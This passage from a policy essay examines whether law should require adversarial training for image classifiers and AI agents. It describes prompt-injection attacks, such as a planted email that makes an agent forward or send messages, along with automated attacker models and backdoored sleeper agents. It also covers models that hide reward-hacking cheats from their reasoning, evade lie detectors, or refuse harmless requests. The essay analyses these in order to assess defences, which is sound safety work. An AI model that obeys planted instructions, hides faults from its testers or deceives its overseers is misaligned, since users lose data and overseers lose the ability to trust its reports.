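Someone who sticks tape on a road sign changes a small part of the picture by far more than 8/255 and leaves the rest alone. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) tested defences against such attacks, including printed spectacle frames and stickers on stop signs. Standard adversarial training and randomised smoothing gave little protection. The researchers then trained models on pictures into which an attack had pasted a small, carefully chosen rectangle, and these models resisted the physical attacks well. Adversarial training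 can help against stickers, but only if the developer trains on something like stickers. A clause that copied the leaderboard's limit on pixel changes would protect against an attack that few owners of road cameras will ever face.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's score for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 models listed by RobustBench. Where a published figure existed for the same architecture with ordinary training, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the per-value budget and 4.0 points with the total-distance budget. The average loss was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

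These are estimates, because Bunzel took the ordinary scores from papers and model libraries and did not retrain the models. Exact matches existed for only 90 of the 186. Some robust models also had more training data than their ordinary counterparts, which understates their loss of accuracy. But an average over models going back to 2018 overstates what a developer would lose today. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

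Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that it can be inherent in the data, using a mathematical model of which the example with 901 measurements is an instance. To beat 95% there, a classifier has to side with the weak measurements whenever they contradict the strong one. But an attacker can create exactly that contradiction in objects where the strong measurement was right. If *p* is the reliability of the strong measurement and the classifier's clean error is at most *δ*, then

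$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When *p* is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. No training method can exceed this limit, because it comes from the data.

Photographs may not resemble that example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between pictures of different classes in several standard image sets. The classes were further apart than the usual budgets could bridge, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist in principle. They attribute the loss to training methods and to how well networks generalise to new pictures. This explanation fits the steady improvement since 2018 better than a fixed limit does. But nobody has yet found a way to train such a classifier, so the finding is of little help to a developer who must comply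 now.

Some later designs come close to removing the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. MixedNUTS, from 2024, blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. RobustBench lists it at 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, and its clean score is slightly above that of the ordinary network on the same list. The comparison favors MixedNUTS because it uses two large networks and 50 million synthetic images. A drafter who looked only at CIFAR-10 would also underestimate the loss on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models average 74.87% clean accuracy, compared with 90% for the median ordinary model trained without extra data.

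### Classes, privacy and computation

Average accuracy can hide very poor results on individual classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit on perturbation size and measured its accuracy on each class. The network correctly classified 93% of clean car images and 67% of attacked ones, compared with 65% and 17% for cats. Ordinary training leaves much smaller differences between classes. Classes that are already hard to tell apart, such as cats and dogs, lose the most accuracy when the model must also classify slightly altered versions of each picture correctly.

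Xu and colleagues reduced the disparity by giving the lagging classes more weight during training and adjusting their budgets. This helps only if the developer measures each class, and a requirement stated as an average would not make developers do that. The weak class could be stop signs in a classifier that reads road signs, or it could correspond to a group protected by discrimination law in a classifier that assesses people.

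Adversarial training can also make a model leak more about its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to determine whether a particular record was in its training set. For a model trained on hospital scans, a correct guess can disclose that a person was a patient. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran such attacks in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, testing models trained with six defences on three image sets. The attacker's advantage over random guessing was up to 4.5 times as large as with an undefended model.

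The privacy leak arises because adversarial training makes the model stable around each example it has seen, and this stability does not fully carry over to new examples. An attacker can use the difference to work out which examples the model was trained on. Training on millions of synthetic images should reduce the leak, since it narrows that difference and reduces each real record's influence on the model. A developer would still have to check whether it does, and RobustBench publishes no privacy figures.

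The extra computation follows from the procedure itself. Each step of the attack takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back, about as much work as an ordinary training update. If the attack takes *k* steps, each update costs roughly *k* + 1 times as much:

- With one step, training costs about twice as much.
- With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it costs about eight times as much.
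- With the 40 steps they used on MNIST, it costs about 41 times as much.

Researchers have found ways to make adversarial training faster. *You Only Propagate Once*, a 2019 method, reaches 87.20% clean accuracy and 44.83% robust accuracy on RobustBench, matching a network of the same architecture trained by Mądry's method. But faster methods can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100 at four attack budgets. At the smallest budget, a one-step method called N-FGSM scored 22.68% under AutoAttack, against 23.78% for ten-step training. At the largest, it scored 0%, against 4.13%. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist only the one-step attack. A correction proposed in the same paper raised the one-step score to 3.46%.

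Developers at the top of the leaderboard have meanwhile put the savings and much more into larger networks and synthetic data. A rule requiring near-record results would favour companies that can afford such training runs. Smaller firms would mostly have to start from a robust model that someone else had trained, as the fraud team in ETSI's guide does.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input that HITRUST's draft lists beside adversarial training, gives a different kind of assurance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than a certain total distance can alter the result of that vote. In its simplest form the distance, called the certified radius, is

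$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If an attacker moves the input a short distance, the noisy copies of the old and new inputs mostly overlap. The proof uses this overlap to bound how much the vote can change. In the worst case, a move of length *r* lowers the winning label's share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*. With σ at 0.5 and a winning share of 90%, the radius is 0.64. A share of 99% raises it to 1.16.

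No later attack within the radius can overturn the certificate. The leader's 73.71% on CIFAR-10 could still fall, because it reflects only the attacks tried so far. The certificate therefore has an advantage for a regulator who wants a result that will still be true in five years.

The method takes a lot of computation, though. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, while an adversarially trained network can classify a picture in one run. Classifying a picture without certifying the answer takes fewer copies. Noise strong enough to give a useful radius also hides detail the classifier needs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.1%, because the operator estimates *p* from a sample.

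The radius is also small. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 colour values, so a total distance of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by a third of one step out of 255. The radius would have to be about 6.1, twelve times as large, to cover every attack within the leaderboard's limit of four steps per value. Smoothing therefore suits threats that a developer can describe as a limited total distance, but it can't replace adversarial training against per-value changes.

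Other methods prove robustness to per-value changes directly, but they reduce accuracy even more. The one model that RobustBench describes as verifiably robust on CIFAR-10 has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, almost equal to the 32.64% it scores under attack, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Proofs also depend on the software that checks them, and Talluri notes that one benchmark exposed bugs in three established verification tools.

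### Which classifiers could support a requirement

How often attacks occur decides much of the matter. If every mistake costs the same, adversarial training reduces the total number of mistakes when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{\text{clean accuracy lost}}{\text{robust accuracy gained}}$$

where *q* is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Take the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, at 94.78% clean and 0% under attack. Replacing it with the network trained by Mądry's method loses 7.64 points and gains 44.04, so the change pays only if attackers alter about 15% of inputs. Replacing it with the current leader loses 1.10 points and gains 73.71, and the threshold falls to about 1.5%. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the thresholds fall to about 1.7% and 0.15%.

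The calculation assumes an attacker who knows the model and always uses the full budget, so it makes adversarial training look better than it would against a weaker attacker. It also shows why the argument for adversarial training is weak when attackers seldom reach the classifier. For example, a classifier in a camera sealed inside a factory machine would make more mistakes after adversarial training and gain nothing.

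Malware detectors are much better candidates for required adversarial training. Their developers have to expect hostile inputs every day, and they can specify which changes an attacker could make, since the altered program must still run. Adversarial training helps under these conditions, but the figures measured on photographs do not apply to malware, so a drafter would need tests on malware before setting any number. The same reasoning applies to filters that recognise known illegal images, since people make small changes to the files to evade them. Face recognition at an unattended door could also qualify if the training included spectacle frames and other objects a person can wear.

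Aircraft are a harder case. Vidot and colleagues treat adversarial robustness as central to certifying machine learning on board, but they are mostly concerned with abnormal inputs such as noise and sensor faults. A system that finds the runway needs to give stable answers in those conditions, and it also needs its accuracy on clean inputs at every landing. Adversarial training might help a manufacturer build such a system, but a certifier would have more use for a proof or a test that covers the faults that actually occur.

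The case for requiring adversarial training is weakest for classifiers like the one that ranks CVs. An applicant can reword a sentence in many ways, and the size of the change doesn't show whether it is an honest revision or a manipulation. The training set consists of personal data, which makes leakage serious, and the law could be broken if accuracy fell more for some groups of applicants than for others. A drafter could reasonably ask the provider to test for manipulation, but would struggle to justify requiring adversarial training.

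Requiring adversarial training is therefore defensible for a classifier if attackers can easily feed it inputs and the drafter can describe how they are likely to alter those inputs well enough for a developer to train on the alterations. The developer also needs a large enough network and enough data, and users must be able to tolerate some extra mistakes on ordinary inputs, measured separately for each class.

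## Checking the gains and costs in language models and agents

Anyone who can send an email can attack a language model that reads a user's inbox. That is a reason to require adversarial training, but nobody can list all the ways an attacker might word an instruction, so a developer can't train on them all. In developers' own tests, attacks have become much less likely to succeed, but the published figures seldom show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training and how much from a newer model or added filters. Limits on an agent's permissions can prevent some harms without retraining.

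### The attack-and-retrain loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The developer first attacks the model in a simulation of this task. People can write the attacks, or a second model can generate one and revise it based on the assistant's response. The developer then pairs each successful attack with the desired response, which in this case is to summarise the emails without forwarding any.

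The developer can train on the results in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it adjusts the model's parameters to make the desired response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and the developer rewards those that finish the user's task without obeying the planted instruction. The updated model may still fail against untried attacks, so the developer searches for attacks again.

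In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used both kinds of training on Gemini, Google's language model. They wrote varied conversations involving different tools and invented private data, then used automated attacks to produce thousands of planted instructions that made the model leak the data. To get good responses for the pairs, they added a warning to the prompt telling the model not to expose private information, and kept only the responses that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. In effect, they trained the model to behave the same way when the warning was absent.

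OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more automated approach, in which the company trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Rewarding task completion matters because a model that ignored all emails would resist any instructions planted in them but be useless as an assistant. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

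### Why no perturbation budget applies

For an image classifier, the attacker searches for the worst change within a fixed budget. Shi and colleagues write the attacker's aim differently. In simplified notation, it is

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\big[\,\mathcal{A}(M(u,d,a),\,d)\,\big]$$

Here *a* is the text the attacker plants, *u* is the user's request and *d* is the private data. M is the model's output, and 𝒜 equals 1 if that output sends the data to the attacker and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker must choose *a* without knowing the private data, so looks for text that works on average across many users.

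This formula doesn't limit *a*, which can be any text in any language. Capping its length in a rule would achieve little, since one short sentence can carry a harmful instruction. The size of a change also doesn't indicate the right response, though it usually does for a picture. "Forward this to accounts" may be an attack in one inbox and a legitimate request in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for.

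The search is also harder to trust. 𝒜 is either 0 or 1, so a near miss scores the same as a complete failure. Shi and colleagues had trouble getting an automated grader to rank unsuccessful attempts.

A developer can still define the threat in other ways. For each training scenario, OpenAI specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as an email's body or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. A rule could require developers to specify both, though this would not limit what the attacker writes.

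### What the Gemini tests found

Shi and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0, which had no defences, with the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. They attacked both models without external filters. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the attack obtained a passport number. TAP and Actor-Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of characters. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

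| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but the figure is in percentage points. After training, strings found by Beam Search almost never worked, but TAP still succeeded almost every time on the calendar tool. Training also did not reliably increase the number of queries needed to find an attack. TAP's best calendar attack needed 4,320 queries to Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 to the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5.

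The researchers also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers noted that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also newer and more capable. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made the natural-language attacks more effective, since models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. If so, the table understates how much adversarial training helped. Isolating its effect would require comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5, one trained on attacks and one not.

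### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adversarial training loop in practice but doesn't measure its effect. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained an attacker that could test each draft attack in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one example, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

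OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks like this, prioritizing those the agent failed against, and released the new version to all Atlas users. The same update also strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after it. The account shows that a company can run the loop on a live product, but a regulator could not use it to judge whether the retraining worked.

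Later figures are more informative. OpenAI reports that one class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

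OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate for indirect attacks fell to 0.21%. OpenAI credits further training with the GPT-Red method for Astra's resistance. But the test also used attacks from GPT-Red, so it measures resistance to the kind of attacker that OpenAI trained Astra against.

Astra did worse in a test that used 1,810 attacks from the arena run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems under attack. The estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gap between 8.5% and 0.21%, since at a 0.21% success rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is only about 3%. The outside attacks, or the tasks they targeted, were harder for the model. OpenAI ran this test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled,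 so the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% reflects both the model and the safeguards.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI tested Astra without the filters used in production. Half the prompts in the fixed test sets came from an attacker OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could adjust over several turns and differed considerably from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test. This is better evidence that training helps than the Gray Swan result, because filters can't account for it and the attackers were partly new. However, Astra differs from earlier models in many other ways.

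Anthropic's models have the lowest published rates on Gray Swan's test. The security specialist Schneier (2026) quotes the company's figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic put OpenAI's Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, seven percentage points below OpenAI's own figure. A regulator therefore can't safely compare results from two companies' documents, even when the benchmark has the same name.

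Anthropic published results for Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Without safeguards, attacks on the older Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 50.7% of attempts. The drop from 50.7% to 31.5% reflects everything that changed between the two models, not just training on attacks. The much larger drop from 31.5% to 0.5% comes from the safeguards.

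The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But Opus 4.8 had already had the same result in 129 scenarios, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. Such a result is hard to interpret unless the developer states which safeguards were running.

Progress can also reverse. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found several regressions, including weaker protection against prompt injection in Mythos 5 and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all the company's prompt-injection tests, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

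### What the training costs

Training a model to refuse malicious requests may also make it refuse harmless ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. Opus 5.5, by contrast, had the highest rate of helping with legitimate and dual-use security tasks among the models Anthropic compared, but the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

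OpenAI says the trade-off can be avoided. It reports that GPT-Red training left normal capabilities unaffected, though the GPT-Red announcement gives no figures for this. It also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. Shi and colleagues likewise found no noticeable loss in Gemini 2.5, citing its score of 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which matched other top models at the time. That score makes it unlikely that the model suffered a large general loss comparable to the drop in clean accuracy in many robust image classifiers.

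Adversarial training could still make a model worse at specific tasks without lowering its leaderboard score. Users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as a manager's email listing changes to a report. A model trained to resist malicious instructions in emails might ignore the manager's list too, and a general test of conversation would not detect this. To guard against this, a rule could also limit how often a model fails at legitimate tasks, much as the Chinese requirements of 2024 limit refusals of ordinary questions to 5%.

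Repeating adversarial training is expensive. OpenAI has trained stronger attackers over time and used them on each production model since GPT-5.3. Adaptive attackers have defeated many trained defences, and GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5. A model trained against attacks only once will therefore resist an increasingly outdated set of them.

Building GPT-Red took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace (2026) calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Smaller developers could use human testers or automated attacks that need less computation, but would probably find fewer failures. In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%.

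A strong attacker is dangerous in the wrong hands, so OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys to stop criminals from using it. If a law pushed many companies to build such attackers, each would have to secure its own, and a company that bought attacks from a supplier would have to trust the supplier to secure the attacker.

### Filters around the model

An input classifier examines a prompt or retrieved document before the model acts on it, and an output classifier examines the response. The developer can adjust or replace either one without retraining the model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Adversarial training can't easily give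 different users different safeguards, because it changes the model for everyone.

Classifiers produce false alarms too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including correct blocks. A less capable model answered the blocked requests, so a false alarm usually gave the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

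The false alarms have since decreased. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer than Fable 5 had at launch. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but fewer blocks alone don't prove that, since a weaker filter also blocks less.

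These filters mainly stop users from obtaining dangerous help. Detecting prompt injections is a different problem, and the filters Shi and colleagues tried on Gemini 2.0 had middling results. When they set one filter, which flags improbable text, to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless documents, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for an email assistant. If one email in 10,000 is malicious, the filter flags about 100 harmless emails for each malicious one it could catch.

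Keeping the warning that the researchers had used to produce training responses in the prompt was a simpler defence and worked much better. The table shows its effect on the success rate of TAP attacks on the calendar tool, alongside results for safeguards that other developers tested. The two OpenAI rows count unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in difficult workplace tasks.

| System and test | Without the safeguard | With it | Safeguard |
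|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, calendar, TAP | 100% | 10.8% | Warning in the prompt |
| Gemini 2.5, calendar, TAP | 94.6% | 6.2% | Warning in the prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% | Anthropic's safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | Anthropic's safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, workplace tasks | 18.8% | 8.0% | Policy on when to ask the user |
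| GPT-6 Astra, workplace tasks | 3.4% | 3.0% | Policy on when to ask the user |

On the Gemini calendar test, a warning was far more effective than adversarial training, and combining the two was slightly more effective than the warning alone. A law that required the training but not the warning would have mandated the less effective measure. But the warning was an instruction not to expose private information in the response, which would inconvenience a user who wanted the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent.

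Safeguards can also fail when an attacker can keep trying, as in the Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat also reported. In the OpenAI tests, the confirmation policy more than halved unwanted outcomes for Sol but made little difference for Astra, which already had few. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard will help the next model as much as it helped the last one tested.

### Limits on what an agent can do

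Permissions limit what a model can do even if it ignores warnings and confirmation policies. If an email assistant has no access to the function that sends messages, a planted instruction can't make it forward the inbox. The attacker might still distort the assistant's summary of the emails.

*A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that Anthropic warns customers in its documentation that the model's behaviour is not a security control. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the surrounding infrastructure limits which files the agent can open and which network addresses it can contact. Anthropic advises customers to allow only the destinations a task needs, but permission to contact a site covers anything the agent might do there, not just what the customer intended.

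Atlas has similar limits. Fortune (2025) describes a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and a "Watch Mode" that helps users stay aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. OpenAI also designed its agents to ask before certain actions, such as completing a purchase. Confirmations protect only users who read them, and Anthropic warns that frequent requests make people pay less attention to what they approve.

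Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists among the industry's defences, uses information-flow control to track where data came from and block actions that untrusted data should not influence. Microsoft intends it to prevent indirect prompt injection through fixed rules, without relying on the model to detect an attack. The guarantee depends on the labels and rules being right, and strict ones block some tasks that users want done.

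Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful in predictable ways. For example, a browser agent that isn't logged in can compare flights but can't change a booking. An organisation can decide for each task whether that loss is acceptable. If retraining makes a model less useful, the organisation may not find out until the model behaves oddly.

None of this helps much against a jailbreak that aims to obtain harmful text. When a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the harm comes from the answer, which the model needs no permissions to give. Protection then depends on training and classifiers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifiers, so training matters more, although they can also retrain the model.

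### What a requirement could secure

Requiring adversarial training could protect people against attacks that criminals write once and reuse. Shi and colleagues were mainly concerned with these attacks because they are cheap to produce and can target many users at once. Building a highly successful one against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. The success rate of old attacks fell from 92% to 18%, which suggests that a developer that keeps retraining can make many of them ineffective, even if a newer model accounts for some of the improvement.

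A duty to use adversarial training could not guarantee a known level of resistance to new attacks. Without a perturbation budget, a drafter can't define every input the model must withstand. The drafter could instead require training on specified kinds of attack, against specified tools, with a legitimate task to complete in each case. Gemini 2.5 had this kind of training and still failed 94.6% of the time in one test. Developers would also have to repeat the training, at least for each new model and whenever attackers found a serious new method.

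A firm that buys access to a model for its email assistant depends on its supplier for adversarial training, as the fraud team in ETSI's guide does. But the firm can decide whether the assistant may send messages, which accounts it can open and when it has to ask the user.

That decision matters even when the training has worked well. Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt comes from a test and doesn't predict how often real attacks succeed. But if it held in practice, a million planted emails would hijack the assistant 2,000 times. An assistant that can only read and summarise mail might then produce 2,000 misleading summaries, while one that can also send mail could leak the contents of 2,000 inboxes, even though its developer had complied with a duty to train.

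## Checking whether training removes a fault or hides it

After a developer retrains a model on its failures, tests usually find fewer of them. The training could have removed the fault, or the model could still have it and show it only in situations unlike the training cases. Researchers have produced models with faults hidden in this way, sometimes on purpose, and have also found training methods that seem to remove faults. Before requiring developers to train away the faults they find, drafters need a way to check whether the training removed a fault or hid it.

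### Two models with the same score

If the coding agent falsely reports success on 10% of impossible tasks, the developer might build several hundred such tasks and train the agent on them, rewarding honest reports. The agent might learn to admit failure whenever it fails, or only when a task looks like the ones in training, for instance when the code is short and belongs to no real customer.

Both agents earn full reward, so training does not favor the first. Neither gives a false report on further tests of the same kind. When working for customers, the first agent stays honest, but the second still gives a false report on 10% of impossible tasks. The second agent need not be hiding anything on purpose, since it has only learned a narrower rule than the developer wanted.

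More tests of the same sort help less than one might expect. Say the fault appears in a share *f* of cases, and the model recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves well in those. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is

$$\big(1-(1-r)f\big)^n$$

If *f* is 10% and there are 100 tests, a model that never recognises a test has about one chance in 38,000 of passing them all. The chance rises to 37% if the model recognises 90% of tests, and to 90% if it recognises 99% of them.

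Image classifiers seldom raise this problem. Training can hide a classifier's failures from a weak attack, as with the obfuscated gradients reported in 2018, but a stronger attack exposes them, and anyone who knows the right label can see that the answer is wrong. An agent's false progress report makes the evidence a tester would normally use unreliable. The tester then needs another way to find out what the agent did, and must also consider whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody checks.

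### Planted faults and faults that arise in training

Hubinger and colleagues tested this worry directly in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model's trigger was any sign that the year was 2024, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The triggered behaviours, known as backdoors, could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

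That outcome makes sense if the attacks used in training never include the trigger. The training then penalises misbehaviour only when the trigger is absent, so the model appears to have improved to testers who don't know the trigger.

A planted fault may be harder to remove than an accidental one, though. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately taught their models to distinguish triggered prompts from all others, and adversarial training sharpened that distinction. An accidental fault is not designed to appear only under a trigger, so it may show up in many contexts, where testers can find it and developers can train against it.

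Experiments on accidental faults give mixed results. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. Its coding tasks had loopholes that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway in most training runs.

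The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In runs where the models had learned about the loopholes from invented documents, one small model failed a test about framing a colleague 65% of the time, while a larger model failed it 15% of the time in one run. Golechha and colleagues also saw models work through a problem honestly in their written reasoning and then submit a cheat they hadn't mentioned. A developer who relied on that reasoning would have missed the fault, which had arisen without anyone planting it.

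### Faults that return in another context

The more recent *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that retraining can hide a fault from a test without fully removing it. It was already known that a model trained only to write insecure code also begins to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers trained GPT-4o in this way, then trained it further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Malicious answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When a prompt asked the model to format its answer as Python code, malicious answers were about ten times as common as on the standard questions.

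The rate was ten times the standard one but still only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400. That total comes from eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, so the result is weak evidence on its own. The further training had also reduced the misbehaviour under the coding prompt, which counts as partial repair.

The same researchers got a much larger effect by mixing the good and bad examples, as might happen when faulty data gets into a large training set. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% under the coding prompt. For GPT-4.1, the rate under the coding prompt was 31.2%. Both models would have passed a safety test made up of ordinary questions.

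Neither experiment used adversarial training in the strict sense, because the good examples were ordinary conversations, not attacks aimed at the fault. A developer who suspected that code formatting mattered could have trained on prompts that used it, but they would have to suspect it first, and a very large number of contexts might matter. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers had found a similar pattern in the model that learned to cheat, after retraining it using human ratings.

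### Training with an imperfect lie detector

Settings that an outsider would never see can affect whether training repairs a fault or teaches a model to evade detection. The clearest demonstration is Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They trained small language models on questions where a lie would please the person rating the answer. A detector used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to flag likely lies. The model earned 2 points for an undetected lie and 1 for the truth, and lost 1 for a detected lie.

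If the detector caught a share *d* of lies at random, a lie would earn 2 − 3*d* on average, which is more than an honest answer would earn only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. In the experiment, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time even when the detector caught about 70% of the lies in the original data. The models had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of the answers were lies.

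A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original, honest model pushed the rate of lying towards zero, even with the 70% detector. A different algorithm, which trained the model on a fixed set of answers and so gave it no chance to try new ones, held the rate below 25% at realistic detector accuracies.

Cundy and Gleave built an incentive to lie into the rewards, which a careful developer would try not to do. They also used a single dataset and models of at most eight billion parameters, so regulators can't simply adopt the 70% figure as a threshold. Golechha and colleagues found that a higher drift penalty went with more cheating that the model omitted from its written reasoning, so the penalty does not always favour openness. Two developers could truthfully report that they had "trained the model against deception" when training had removed the fault in one model and hidden it in the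 other.

### Models that recognise tests

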